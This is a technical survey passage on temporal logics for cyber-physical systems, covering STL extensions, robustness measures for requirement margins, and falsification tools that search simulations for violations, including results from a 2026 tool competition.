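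The theorem does not carry over to sampled events, which are easier for tools to handle. To match first-order logic on sampled events, Ho and colleagues (2018) had to add generalised versions of "until" and "since" to MTL. By contrast, TPTL with "since" has the same expressive power on sampled events as in continuous time, according to Holla, Deka and D'Souza in *On the Expressive Equivalence of TPTL in the Pointwise and Continuous Semantics*. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) defines a logic with recursion that is strictly more expressive than both MTL and TPTL on event sequences. The drawback of this much expressive power appears mainly in proofs, since no algorithm can decide for every formula of full MTL or TPTL whether any behaviour satisfies it.

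### Remembering a measurement

A surgical robot may have to move its tool aside after an alarm and then bring it back. The requirement could be "From five to six seconds after the alarm, the tool is within 1 mm of where it was when the alarm sounded." STL cannot express this because its predicates compare current signal values with a constant, and nobody knows the position at the alarm when writing the formula. TPTL cannot express it either, because it stores times but not measurements.

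*On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics* (2012) extended STL with an operator that freezes a signal's current value for later comparison. The extended logic is called STL\*. If the prefix p₀. stores the present position under the name p₀, the requirement becomes

G (↑alarm → p₀.G_[5,6] distance(p, p₀) ≤ 1)

It would be a mistake to write F_[0,5] instead of G_[5,6]. At the moment of the alarm p and p₀ are equal, so the "eventually" would be true at once, wherever the tool went afterwards. (The original STL\* allowed only linear comparisons. It could require each coordinate to be within 1 mm of its old value, which describes a cube and not a sphere.)

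Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024), in *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators*, say only that researchers believe STL cannot express such properties. For the tool's return, a short argument proves this on sampled signals. An STL formula has finitely many predicates, but a line has infinitely many positions, so two positions on it, P and Q, must make exactly the same predicates true. Let R be the point on the same line that is 1 mm from P, on the side away from Q. Suppose two recordings differ only in the sample at the alarm, where the tool is at P in the first and at Q in the second. In both, the tool is at R from the next sample on. At every sample, each predicate has the same truth value in both recordings, so the formula also has the same truth value for both, although only the first complies with the requirement.

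STL can approximate the requirement if the workspace is divided into cells and the formula has one clause per cell. A cube with 100 mm sides contains a million cells of one cubic millimetre, so this is hardly practical. It is much easier to have a program store the position at each alarm and output the distance d from it. The formula is then just G (↑alarm → G_[5,6] d ≤ 1), but part of the requirement is now in code that somebody must check separately. A second alarm within six seconds overwrites the stored position, just as it reset the stopwatch.

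The external program is simple because the alarm marks the moment to store. In other requirements any moment might be the right one. Ghorbel and Prabhu's example is a local maximum, a moment whose value the signal does not exceed for the next five seconds:

F (s₀.G_[0,5] s ≤ s₀)

A straightforward monitor has to try every sample as s₀. With two nested freeze operators it has to try every pair of samples, and with three, every triple. Ghorbel and Prabhu reduced this work by processing whole intervals in which a subformula stays true. Their method took about 3 minutes to check 10,000 samples against a formula with two nested operators. With three, it took about 22 minutes to check 1,000 samples, which is ten seconds of surgery at 100 readings a second.

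They expect two nested operators to suffice for most engineering properties. One of their examples requires a signal to settle near the average of its values at two earlier events, and they conjecture that one stored value is not enough to express this. *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL over ω-Data Words* (2013) proves a result of this kind for a related logic, TPTL, which can express strictly more properties of data-value sequences with two stored values than with one.

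### Spikes, oscillations and overshoot

Control engineers often care about the shape of a signal. Boufaied and colleagues (2021) classified signal-based requirements from aerospace, and another group did the same for cars. Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli (2026) compared the two taxonomies in *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* and found very similar classes. The aircraft examples below are theirs. The last column follows from what STL predicates can compare.

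| Class | Example | In plain STL |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on values | the altitude sent to the autopilot is always at least 1,000 m above ground | direct |
| Relation in time | the autopilot takes full control within 10 s of activation | direct |
| Functional relation | fuel consumption is quadratic in speed | direct, with a tolerance |
| Spike | no spike above 100 V reaches the actuators | possible if the normal voltage is known |
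| Oscillation | the aircraft's nose does not swing from side to side with a period under 3 s for more than 10 s | possible around a known average |
| Rise time | in a climb from 8,000 to 10,000 m, the aircraft gets from 8,200 to 9,800 m within 180 s | direct for this climb; a rule for all climbs needs the old altitude |
| Overshoot | in the same climb, the aircraft never exceeds 10,020 m | direct for this climb; a general rule must recognise the change of target |

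The automotive taxonomy also has classes for settling time and for the error that remains once a system has settled.

Oscillation shows how the difficulty arises. If the average is zero, one full swing with an amplitude of at least A is

s > A ∧ F_[0,1.5] (s < −A ∧ F_[0,1.5] s > A)

and longer oscillations need more layers. If the average drifts to 2A, the signal can swing between A and 3A without ever falling below −A, and the formula misses it. STL\* can measure each swing from wherever the signal happens to be:

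s₀.F_[0,1.5] (s ≤ s₀ − 2A ∧ s₁.F_[0,1.5] s ≥ s₁ + 2A)

A filter that removes the average before monitoring would have a similar effect in plain STL, but the engineer must then decide how slow a change must be to count as drift. Missing a real oscillation can be serious. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of an oil drill, where a bit that repeatedly sticks and comes free damages the pipes.

Formulas for overshoot are usually triggered by a sudden change in the target value, and then limit how far the actual value may go beyond the new target. Mandrioli and colleagues found that STL templates of this kind apply only to traces in which the target changes in steps. But many test traces connect the chosen target values with straight lines. If the trigger is a rise in the target of at least 500 metres between two samples, a gradual ramp never triggers the formula, so it is true whatever the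 aircraft does.

Their alternative, Signal-Spectrum Temporal Logic (S2TL), describes a signal by its frequencies and how their strength changes over time. A regular oscillation appears as one strong frequency, and overshoot as a frequency that is stronger in the aircraft's response than in the target signal. In tests with drone and aircraft requirements, S2TL could also assess the traces with straight-line changes. Where S2TL and STL both applied, they captured the intended property about equally well. S2TL tolerated constant offsets and high-frequency noise much better than STL did, but the two tolerated random noise at all frequencies about equally well.

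Frequency analysis reduces time resolution, because distinguishing two frequencies 0.1 hertz apart takes about ten seconds of signal. A monitor for slow oscillations therefore cannot give an early warning.

Some engineers prefer one richer language to a separate extension for each problem. In *Trace-Checking CPS Properties*, Menghi, Viganò and colleagues (2020) consider existing languages often too weak for requirements that link software with physical components. They tried their own Hybrid Logic of Signals on an industrial satellite case. Requirements about objects in camera images need still other logics.

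### Adding up over time

The requirement "The instrument delivers no more than 500 joules of heat to the tissue in total" depends on the whole history of the operation. Even in STL\*, as Ghorbel and Prabhu define it, a predicate can use only the current sample and the values saved by freeze operators. Each operator saves one past value, but the total heat depends on all of them.

The argument about P and Q applies again. There are two different power levels that make the same predicates true, and the rest of the operation can be chosen so that the total is just below the limit with one level and just above it with the other. No STL formula can distinguish the two operations on sampled signals.

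If the instrument only switches between off and a single power level, the total depends only on the number of samples at which it is on. An STL formula could then express the requirement for an operation of fixed length by listing every permitted pattern, but at 100 samples a second, even ten seconds have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* handles this kind of requirement directly, with an operator for the total time during which a condition holds.

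For heat, the practical solution is to integrate the power outside the logic and record the result as a signal E. The requirement then becomes the simple formula G (E ≤ 500). However, errors in the power measurement also accumulate in E. If the sensor reads 0.1 watts too low, E is 360 joules too low after an hour, which is most of the allowance. The formula also no longer shows when the count began. If the monitor restarts halfway through the operation and sets E to zero, the patient may receive almost twice the permitted heat without a violation.

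### Claims about more than one run

Aviation authorities often state safety targets as rates. Sogokon and colleagues quote guidance that ties the acceptable risk of unmanned aircraft to the fatality rates of general aviation, measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. MTL and STL cannot express such a target, even with extra signals in the trace, because a formula is true or false of one trace, while a rate describes a whole population of flights.

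Engineers can write a formula φ for a single run and state the probability outside the formula, as in "A run satisfies φ with a probability of at least 99.9%." Probabilistic temporal logics have an operator for such statements. Either way, someone must specify how likely the various situations are, and the number of test runs needed grows quickly as the target becomes stricter. If 3,000 independent and representative simulated drives all satisfy φ, the probability of a violation is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million drives without a violation.

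Metric temporal logic also cannot compare runs, so it cannot express a requirement such as "If the measured position of a pedestrian changes by 10 cm, the car's speed never changes by more than 1 km/h." Two drives may violate this requirement even if each looks reasonable by itself. *A Semantic Model for Interacting Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) separates properties of single traces from properties of sets of traces, often called hyperproperties, and describes the second kind as strictly more expressive.

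A test program can work around this for two runs by placing their traces side by side and treating them as one trace with twice as many signals. If the two simulations differ only in the pedestrian's measured position, the requirement is G (|v₁ − v₂| ≤ 1), where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds in the two runs. The method needs matched runs, which a simulator can produce but a car on the road cannot. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since 1,000 runs form 499,500 pairs. The method does not cover requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that …", because a single pair cannot show that a run has no suitable partner.

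A trace also records only what a machine did, not what it could have done. LTL cannot express the requirement "It is always possible for the robot to reach D", an example from Sogokon and colleagues, and adding time windows does not help. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it describes the branching futures open at each moment. The CTL formula is AG EF (robot at D), which means that from every state the robot can get into, at least one possible future leads to D.

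STL cannot directly express the requirement that a car always be able to stop in time, but an engineer can use a calculation instead. A program computes the stopping distance at every moment, and the formula requires it to be shorter than the free road ahead. The stopping distance comes from a model of the brakes and the road surface, so on unexpected ice the formula can remain true even when the car can no longer stop in time.

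## Measuring how nearly a requirement is violated

A verdict of "true" does not show how close a car came to breaking a rule. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) illustrates this with two signals that must rise above 10 within two time units whenever they drop below −10. Both comply, but one only barely does, and a little noise makes it fail.

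Their solution, which they first proposed for sampled traces in 2006, is a number called robustness. It is positive when the requirement is met and negative when it is violated, and its size gives the margin. For a speed limit, robustness is the limit minus the highest speed reached. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate a car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In one run it peaks just below 119.6, so the robustness is +0.42. In another, with full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21. Many of the search algorithms in the next section look for violations by trying to push this number below zero.

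### From predicates to the whole formula

For longer formulas, the calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| d < 10 | 10 − d, the signed distance from the threshold |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G_[a,b] φ | the infimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
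| F_[a,b] φ | the supremum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | the supremum, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the infimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to, but not including, t′ |

On a sampled trace, the infimum and supremum are the smallest and largest values. Continuous time needs the more general terms because a signal can approach a value without reaching it. Donzé and Maler (2010) restate the rules for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* and point out that the same rules also give ordinary truth values. If every predicate counts as +1 when true and −1 when false, the whole formula evaluates to +1 or −1 in the same way.

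The rule for "until" is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a surgical robot must keep its force at or below 2 newtons until the needle is at least 5 mm deep, which must happen within 2 seconds. Samples at 0, 1 and 2 seconds show forces of 1.2, 1.7 and 1.9 newtons and depths of 2, 5.5 and 7 mm. Each sample is a candidate for the moment of arrival:

- At 0 seconds, the depth margin is −3.
- At 1 second, the depth margin is 0.5 and the force margin before that was 0.8. The smaller is 0.5.
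- At 2 seconds, the depth margin has grown to 2, but the smallest earlier force margin is now 0.3.

The best candidate is the one at 1 second, so the robustness is 0.5.

The implication "if φ then ψ" means "φ is false or ψ is true", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t). For the braking example from the section on formulas, this is the larger of d − 10 and the maximum value of b − 4 before the deadline, where d is the gap in metres and b is the deceleration in m/s².

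| t (s) | d − 10 | Best b − 4 within 1 s | Larger of the two | Best b − 4 within 0.5 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −3 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outer "always" picks the smallest value. The robustness is therefore +1 with a deadline of one second and −1 with a deadline of half a second, which agrees with the earlier verdicts. (A recording that stops before the formula's horizon yields only upper and lower bounds, which matter for monitoring.)

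### What the margin guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a trace has nonzero robustness r, every trace that stays less than |r| away from it at all times gets the same verdict. In the braking example, the car still passes with the longer deadline and fails with the shorter one even if every sample has errors of less than 1 metre in the gap and less than 1 m/s² in the deceleration.

Zero is excluded because a robustness of 0 does not show whether a requirement is satisfied or violated. A deceleration of exactly 4 satisfies b ≥ 4 and a gap of exactly 10 violates d < 10, yet both predicates have robustness 0. Madsen, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae*, count zero as satisfied and accept that a formula and its negation can then both hold. They regard this as harmless in practice because numerical precision is limited. It is less harmless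 when signals are rounded, because rounding can place a value exactly on the threshold.

The guarantee also depends on how one measures the margin of a predicate. Take the two-second rule for following distance, d − 2v ≥ 0, with a gap d of 31 metres and a speed v of 15 m/s. Donzé and Maler use the value of the expression, which is 1, as the robustness. By their theorem, the verdict stays the same as long as d − 2v changes by less than 1. Changes of less than 1 in each signal can still break the rule. If the gap shrinks by 0.5 and the speed rises by 0.5, the expression falls to −0.5. Fainekos and Pappas use the shortest distance from the measured point to the boundary between true and false. This is 1/√5, or about 0.45, by ordinary geometric distance, and 1/3 if distance is the larger of the changes in the two signals. Recent texts, including the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, use the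 value of the expression, so their robustness figures do not translate directly into sensor tolerances.

Even with proper distances, the rules can understate the margin. Suppose a tool's deviation x from its planned path must always lie between −1 and 2 mm or between −2 and 1 mm. At x = 0 each alternative has a margin of 1 mm, so the robustness is 1 mm. But together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2 mm, so the true margin is 2 mm. In an extreme case, "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" is always true, but its robustness at x = 0 is 0. Fainekos and Pappas therefore call the computed number an estimate of the true distance. Madsen and colleagues state that the computed number equals the true distance, but the example with the two ranges refutes this.

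Any error understates the margin. The margin is exact for a satisfied formula that contains only "and" and "always", with negation applied only to predicates. The braking rule is not in this class, but its margin happens to be exact too, because if the deceleration at 2 seconds were lower by slightly more than 1 m/s², the car would miss the one-second deadline.

The comparisons so far are between sampled traces. To draw conclusions about the motion between samples, we need to know how fast the signals can change. Fainekos and Pappas consider a constant sampling step that divides every time limit in the formula. For formulas with "always" and "eventually" whose windows start at zero, continuous-time robustness then differs from sampled robustness by at most the largest change possible within one step. In the braking example, the gap falls by 3 metres between two samples, so a margin of 1 does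 not guarantee that the requirement holds in continuous time. If neither the gap nor the deceleration can change by more than 6 units per second, sampling every 0.1 seconds reduces the possible error to 0.6, and a margin of 1 would be enough.

Irregular sampling requires a stricter test that first tightens the formula. For example, if samples are at most 0.1 seconds apart, "within 0 to 1 second" becomes "within 0.1 to 0.9 seconds". A window that contains only a single point in time can't be narrowed this way, because nothing would be left of it.

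### Metres against metres per second squared

With the half-second deadline, the robustness of −1 comes from two shortfalls that tie at time 1 second. The gap is 1 metre too short, and the highest deceleration before the deadline is 1 m/s² too low. The rules treat these shortfalls as equal, although one is a length and the other an acceleration.

If the car records the gap in kilometres, the two margins at that moment become −0.001 and −1. The larger is −0.001, so the same drive now seems to violate the requirement only very slightly. With the one-second deadline, the robustness drops from +1 to +0.002, and the decisive moment moves to 0.5 seconds, when the gap was still a safe 12 metres. A change of units never affects the sign of the robustness, but it can change its size and the moment that determines it.

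This seriously hinders the search for violations. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls it the "scale problem" and gives the example of a rule that is violated only when engine speed is high and road speed is low. At every moment of a 30-second drive, the robustness is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. As long as the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the robustness is at least 1,000, whatever the road speed. Road speed affects the robustness only when the engine is already close to 4,000 rpm, so until then the search has no indication that low road speed matters.

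### One instant hides the rest

Taking a minimum or maximum keeps one value and discards the rest. A car that drives 9 metres behind another for an hour and a car that comes that close for only an instant both get a robustness of −1 for "the gap is always at least 10 metres". Donzé and Maler plot three signals against the requirement that a signal be positive at some point in a time window. The first is positive for most of the window, the second has one short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the window ends. All three have the same peak and therefore the same robustness.

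*Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023), on a related logic for tasks with time windows, calls the min/max measure potentially very pessimistic. It adds that this is hard to avoid, because a measure's sign can be right only if the measure takes the most critical moment into account.

The discarded values create flat regions for a search algorithm. In the braking example with the one-second deadline, the robustness is +1 whether the initial gap is 11 metres or 50, so an algorithm that varied only this gap would get the same result from both attempts. The benchmark requirement about first gear is worse because gears are whole numbers. A small change in throttle usually leaves the robustness unchanged, until the gearbox suddenly shifts at a different moment.

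Flat and sloping regions meet at sharp bends, where ordinary derivatives do not exist. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who still use the min/max definition, give this as one reason search tools rely on methods that don't need derivatives.

### Rescaling, averaging and smoothing

Dividing each predicate's margin by a positive constant before combining it with others solves the problem of mixed units. With constants of 100 metres for the gap and 10 m/s² for the deceleration, the robustness for the one-second deadline is 0.02. The guarantee then covers every trace whose gap differs by less than 2 metres and whose deceleration differs by less than 0.2 m/s². Positive constants preserve the sign of the robustness, but the choice of constants determines how many metres of gap count as much as 1 m/s² of braking. One defensible choice is the maximum error of each sensor. A robustness above 1 then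 means that no combination of sensor errors could have changed the verdict.

A single scale for a whole formula can still mislead. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers the formula

G_[0,10] (speed < 50) ∨ F_[0,30] (rpm > 2700)

for a drive in which the speed peaks at 5 in the first ten seconds and the engine at 1,000 revolutions. The two parts have robustness 45 and −1,700, and the "or" selects 45. That is near the maximum of 50 for the speed predicate, but it looks negligible on the engine predicate's scale, which runs from −2,700 to 2,100. The paper therefore scales the result by the range of the predicate that determined it. The method requires realistic ranges for all signals in advance.

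Averaging addresses the masking problem, but an ordinary mean does not preserve the sign guarantee. With the half-second deadline, the five values in the braking table are 4, 2, −1, 1 and 1. Their mean is +1.4, even though the car violated the requirement.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) avoids this by treating satisfaction and violation differently. It first normalises the margins. For an "and" or an "always" over m values η₁ to η_m, the score is

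- ((1 + η₁) × … × (1 + η_m))^(1/m) − 1 if all values are positive
- the sum of the negative values, divided by m, otherwise.

Positive values therefore cannot compensate for a negative one. "Or" and "eventually" follow mirrored rules. In the braking example, if all margins are divided by 10 and the new rule is applied only to the outer "always", the half-second deadline gives a score of −0.1/5 = −0.02. If the car had fallen short by the same amount at all five moments, the score would be −0.1, so the score now depends on how long a violation lasts.

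Averaging loses the guarantee about nearby traces. With the one-second deadline, the score is about 0.17, which would suggest a tolerance of 1.7 m/s² in the original units. But as before, a reduction of just over 1 m/s² at one sample is enough to break the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends averaging to continuous time, and the 2023 paper on time window temporal logic adapts it to that logic. Both versions keep the sign guarantee.

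Gradient-based optimisation works best on a measure without sharp bends. A common device is to replace the minimum of x₁ to x_m by

−(1/k) ln(e^(−k x₁) + … + e^(−k x_m))

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. For the values 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, whose minimum is 1, the result is 0.78 with k = 5. With k = 1 it is −0.23, which wrongly indicates a violation. This smooth minimum is never too high, and it is too low by at most ln(m)/k. The corresponding smooth maximum errs in the opposite direction. A formula that needs both, such as the braking rule, can therefore get the wrong sign either way when its robustness is near zero. Raising k reduces the error but makes the bends sharp again.

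*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) presents other smooth measures, based on a family of means that includes the arithmetic and the geometric. Unless a smooth measure's sign has been proven correct, it is safer to use the measure only to guide the optimisation and to judge the resulting trace by the standard rules.

### Margins in time

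Donzé and Maler introduced time robustness to show how much later the car could have braked, which the measures above do not show. The time robustness of a predicate at time t is how long its truth value stays the same, with a plus sign if the predicate is true and a minus sign if it is false. There is one value looking back from t and another looking ahead. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine the values of the predicates.

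The backward-looking value is a limit on how much later events can happen without changing the verdict. If a car has been braking for two seconds at time t, it could have started almost two seconds later and would still be braking at t. Likewise, the forward-looking value is a limit on how much earlier events can happen.

In the braking example, the gap first falls below 10 metres at 1 second and hard braking starts at 2 seconds, the last sample that meets the one-second deadline. Braking one sample later would have violated the requirement, so the time robustness is 0, although the ordinary robustness is +1. The simulated car that peaked just below 119.6 within the 20-second window has little margin in time either, because it exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes.

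Time robustness avoids the unit problem because every predicate contributes a number of seconds. Its sign reliably shows whether the requirement is satisfied, except at zero. But it gives no protection against sensor errors, and it can hide differences between traces, as ordinary robustness does. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) attributes this second problem to the minimum, which both measures use.

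Donzé and Maler's two values are also limited because each covers shifts in only one direction. A pedestrian may step onto the road earlier than expected while the car arrives later. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two predicates, p and q, in which "p or q" stays true under shifts of two steps if both predicates move earlier or both move later. If p moves one step earlier and q two steps later, the formula becomes false. The paper's combined measure counts only the time for which the truth value is constant both before and after t. In the example it is 1, and the formula stays true under any mixture of shifts of up to one step.

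They also tested the measures on a simulated robot that had to reach one zone between time steps 10 and 14 and another between steps 19 and 23. When they planned the route to maximize tolerance of early events, that tolerance was 10, but the tolerance of delays was 0. With the combined measure, the robot could run up to four steps early or late, but planning took about 12 seconds instead of 3.

Donzé and Maler also consider both kinds of margin together. They raise the threshold of every predicate by an amount c and compute the time robustness of the stricter requirement. Repeating this for different values of c shows how much delay a car can tolerate if, say, its gap must exceed the legal minimum by 2 metres rather than 1.

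## Searching simulations for violations

A driver can move the throttle and brake in infinitely many ways during a 20-second drive, but a test team can simulate perhaps a few thousand of them. Falsification chooses which inputs to simulate by using robustness, the signed margin by which a trace satisfies a formula. *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) describes how to turn the search for a violation into a search for the trace with the lowest robustness. The search can stop at the first trace with negative robustness, because that trace is a counterexample.

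### One requirement, step by step

The requirement AT1 concerns the same simulated car with automatic transmission as the gear requirement AT5. The car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds:

G_[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The car starts from rest. The throttle can take values from 0 to 100 and the brake values from 0 to 325. In the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use as their running example, the search goes as follows:

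1. Describe the input by a few numbers. Seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over a 50-second drive, serve as control points, and a smooth curve connects them. Each candidate input is then a list of ten numbers.
2. Simulate the drive.
3. Compute the robustness, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. If the result is below zero, stop. Otherwise choose ten new numbers and return to step 2.

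Suppose the first list has full throttle at the first three control points and zeros everywhere else. The third control point lies at 16.7 seconds, so the throttle is already closing when the 20 seconds end. This is the near miss from the previous section, with a peak speed of 119.6 and a robustness of about +0.4. If the next list has full throttle at all seven points and no braking, the car reaches 120.2. The search then ends because the robustness is about −0.2, and a negative value means a violation.

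A person can easily find an input that violates AT1, but the search is hard for an algorithm that works only with numbers. Even full throttle with no braking exceeds the limit by just 0.2, so a violating input has to be very close to that extreme. If six of the ten numbers each had to lie in the best tenth of their range, only one random list in a million would qualify. Some of the numbers, such as the throttle settings at 41.7 and 50 seconds, also come too late to affect the speed at 20 seconds, but an algorithm without the formula can only discover this by trial.

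*PSY-TaLiRo* (2021) presents a Python toolbox, also written Ψ-TaLiRo, that treats the requirement, the system and the search algorithm as interchangeable parts. The system can be a simulation, control software connected to simulated surroundings, or physical hardware.

Control points suit inputs that a tester can set freely, such as a pedal position. They do not suit the camera images of a self-driving car, because what the camera sees depends on where the car has driven. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, therefore search over descriptions of the surroundings and let the simulator produce the images. (The section on learned perception returns to tests of this kind.)

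### Choosing the next input

Falsification tools differ mainly in step 4. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls two MATLAB toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, benchmark standards. One of S-TaLiRo's algorithms, simulated annealing, changes the current input slightly and simulates the result. If the robustness falls, the search continues from the new input. If it rises by Δ, the search may still move there, typically with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over time. For example, the search accepts a step that raises the robustness by 1 about 61% of the time when T = 2, but less than 1% of the time when T = 0.2. Accepting such steps early on helps the search escape from inputs that have lower robustness than all their neighbours but still satisfy the requirement.

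Annealing takes each step from its current position and makes little use of earlier simulations. Bayesian optimisation, the method behind Ψ-TaLiRo's competition entry, uses all of them. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of every untried input and gives a standard deviation for the uncertainty. The next input is often the one with the greatest expected improvement over the lowest robustness found so far. Suppose that lowest value is 2. An input with a predicted robustness of 1.5 and almost no uncertainty has an expected improvement of 0.5. Another input has a worse prediction, 3, but its standard deviation is also 3, which gives it an expected improvement of about 0.76, so the search tries it next.

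In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) note that fitting the model and choosing the next point take considerable computation, so the method is worthwhile when simulations are slow. The method also assumes that similar inputs have similar robustness. This assumption fails when a gearbox suddenly shifts at a different moment.

A Gaussian process of this kind predicts only the final score. Other tools build a surrogate, which imitates the system itself but takes less computation. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) draws this distinction and presents a surrogate made of learnt differential equations. ARIsTEO, which is meant for models that take hours to run once, fits a simple model to the original simulation, searches that model for a violation, and then tests the input that caused it on the original. If the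 violation is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the new data to improve the surrogate and searches again. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), it found 23.9% more violations than S-TaLiRo in 31.3% less time. On an industrial model, it needed about four hours per violation, while S-TaLiRo found none in four hours.

FReaK calculates which input to test instead of using trial and error on the surrogate. It adds variables to the system until linear equations approximately describe the motion. It can then compute the set of all reachable states from these equations, and a solver finds the least robust trajectory within that set. FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real simulator and retrains the surrogate if the requirement still holds.

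FalCAuN, which originated in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), instead uses simulations to learn a finite-state machine that approximates the car's behaviour, then applies model checking to it. It can reuse the same machine for several requirements. For the transmission model, it allows only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325), with a new choice every two seconds. That still leaves 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, input sequences for the first 20 seconds. The coarse time steps rule out requirements with very short windows, such as 0.05 seconds, and the method can miss what happens between steps.

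The tools described so far fix the whole input before the simulation starts. CRLFal instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the input piece by piece in response to what the system is doing. After each piece, a monitor computes how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, and this number is the network's reward. *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Moradi, Van Acker and Denil, 2023) used a reward derived from STL requirements to decide which faults to inject into the signals of a cruise control and an emergency braking model. This method found more faults, and more severe ones, than random injection.

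### The 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues compare eight tools on five synthetic models and on models of a transmission, a fuel controller, a levitating magnet, five cars in a line, an F-16 that must avoid the ground, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Random sampling served as a baseline. The table shows selected results for the competition's prescribed input format, which holds inputs constant between evenly spaced jumps. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in brackets.

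| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 |
| AT54: after a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 |
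| CC2: for 70 s, the gap between cars 4 and 5 always reaches 15 within the next 30 s | 10 (12) | 10 (11) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1.1) | 10 (15) |
| CC4: for 65 s, a 5-second period with a gap of at least 8 always starts within the next 30 s | 0 | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | no data | 1 |
| PM: the pacemaker's pulse count reaches 8 within 10 s and never exceeds 15 | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | no data | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (201) |

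(The means cover successful trials only. Ψ-TaLiRo's published means for partly successful requirements evidently count failed trials as 1,500 simulations, so the table omits them.)

ForeSee is designed to avoid the scale problem described in the previous section. It computes robustness for selected parts of the formula and treats the others as true or false. GLLMPro prompts a language model for inputs.

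Random sampling does surprisingly well. On AT6b it found a violation in all ten trials, while ARIsTEO found one in four trials and Ψ-TaLiRo in six. On CC2 it needed 12 simulations on average, while ForeSee never found a violation. Finding violations of many of these requirements is therefore weak evidence that a tool is effective, unless it needs far fewer simulations than random sampling. AT1 and CC4 are more informative because random sampling failed on them in every trial.

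ATheNA, another entrant, combines robustness with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For AT1, this second score carries 60% of the weight and rewards high throttle and little braking, which is the correct strategy. ATheNA still found no violation in any of its ten trials. It uses simulated annealing, and moving towards the right corner of the input space is apparently not enough when the violating region is so small.

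The organisers named no winner, and the conditions differed too much for a ranking. CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations per trial. Ψ-TaLiRo had a limit of 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, and its results are from the previous year. ATheNA's hand-written scores were based on a detailed study of the benchmark models, and a team with an unfamiliar system would have to do such a study first. Simulation counts also exclude the time a tool spends on its own calculations.

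Counterexamples are easy to check, and the organisers checked them wherever their software supported the model. Some of FalCAuN's results failed the check because its time steps were too coarse. In another case, the rules required a throttle angle below 61.2 degrees. The tool's original value was below that limit, but its export file rounded the value to exactly 61.2, so the checking program rejected the input.

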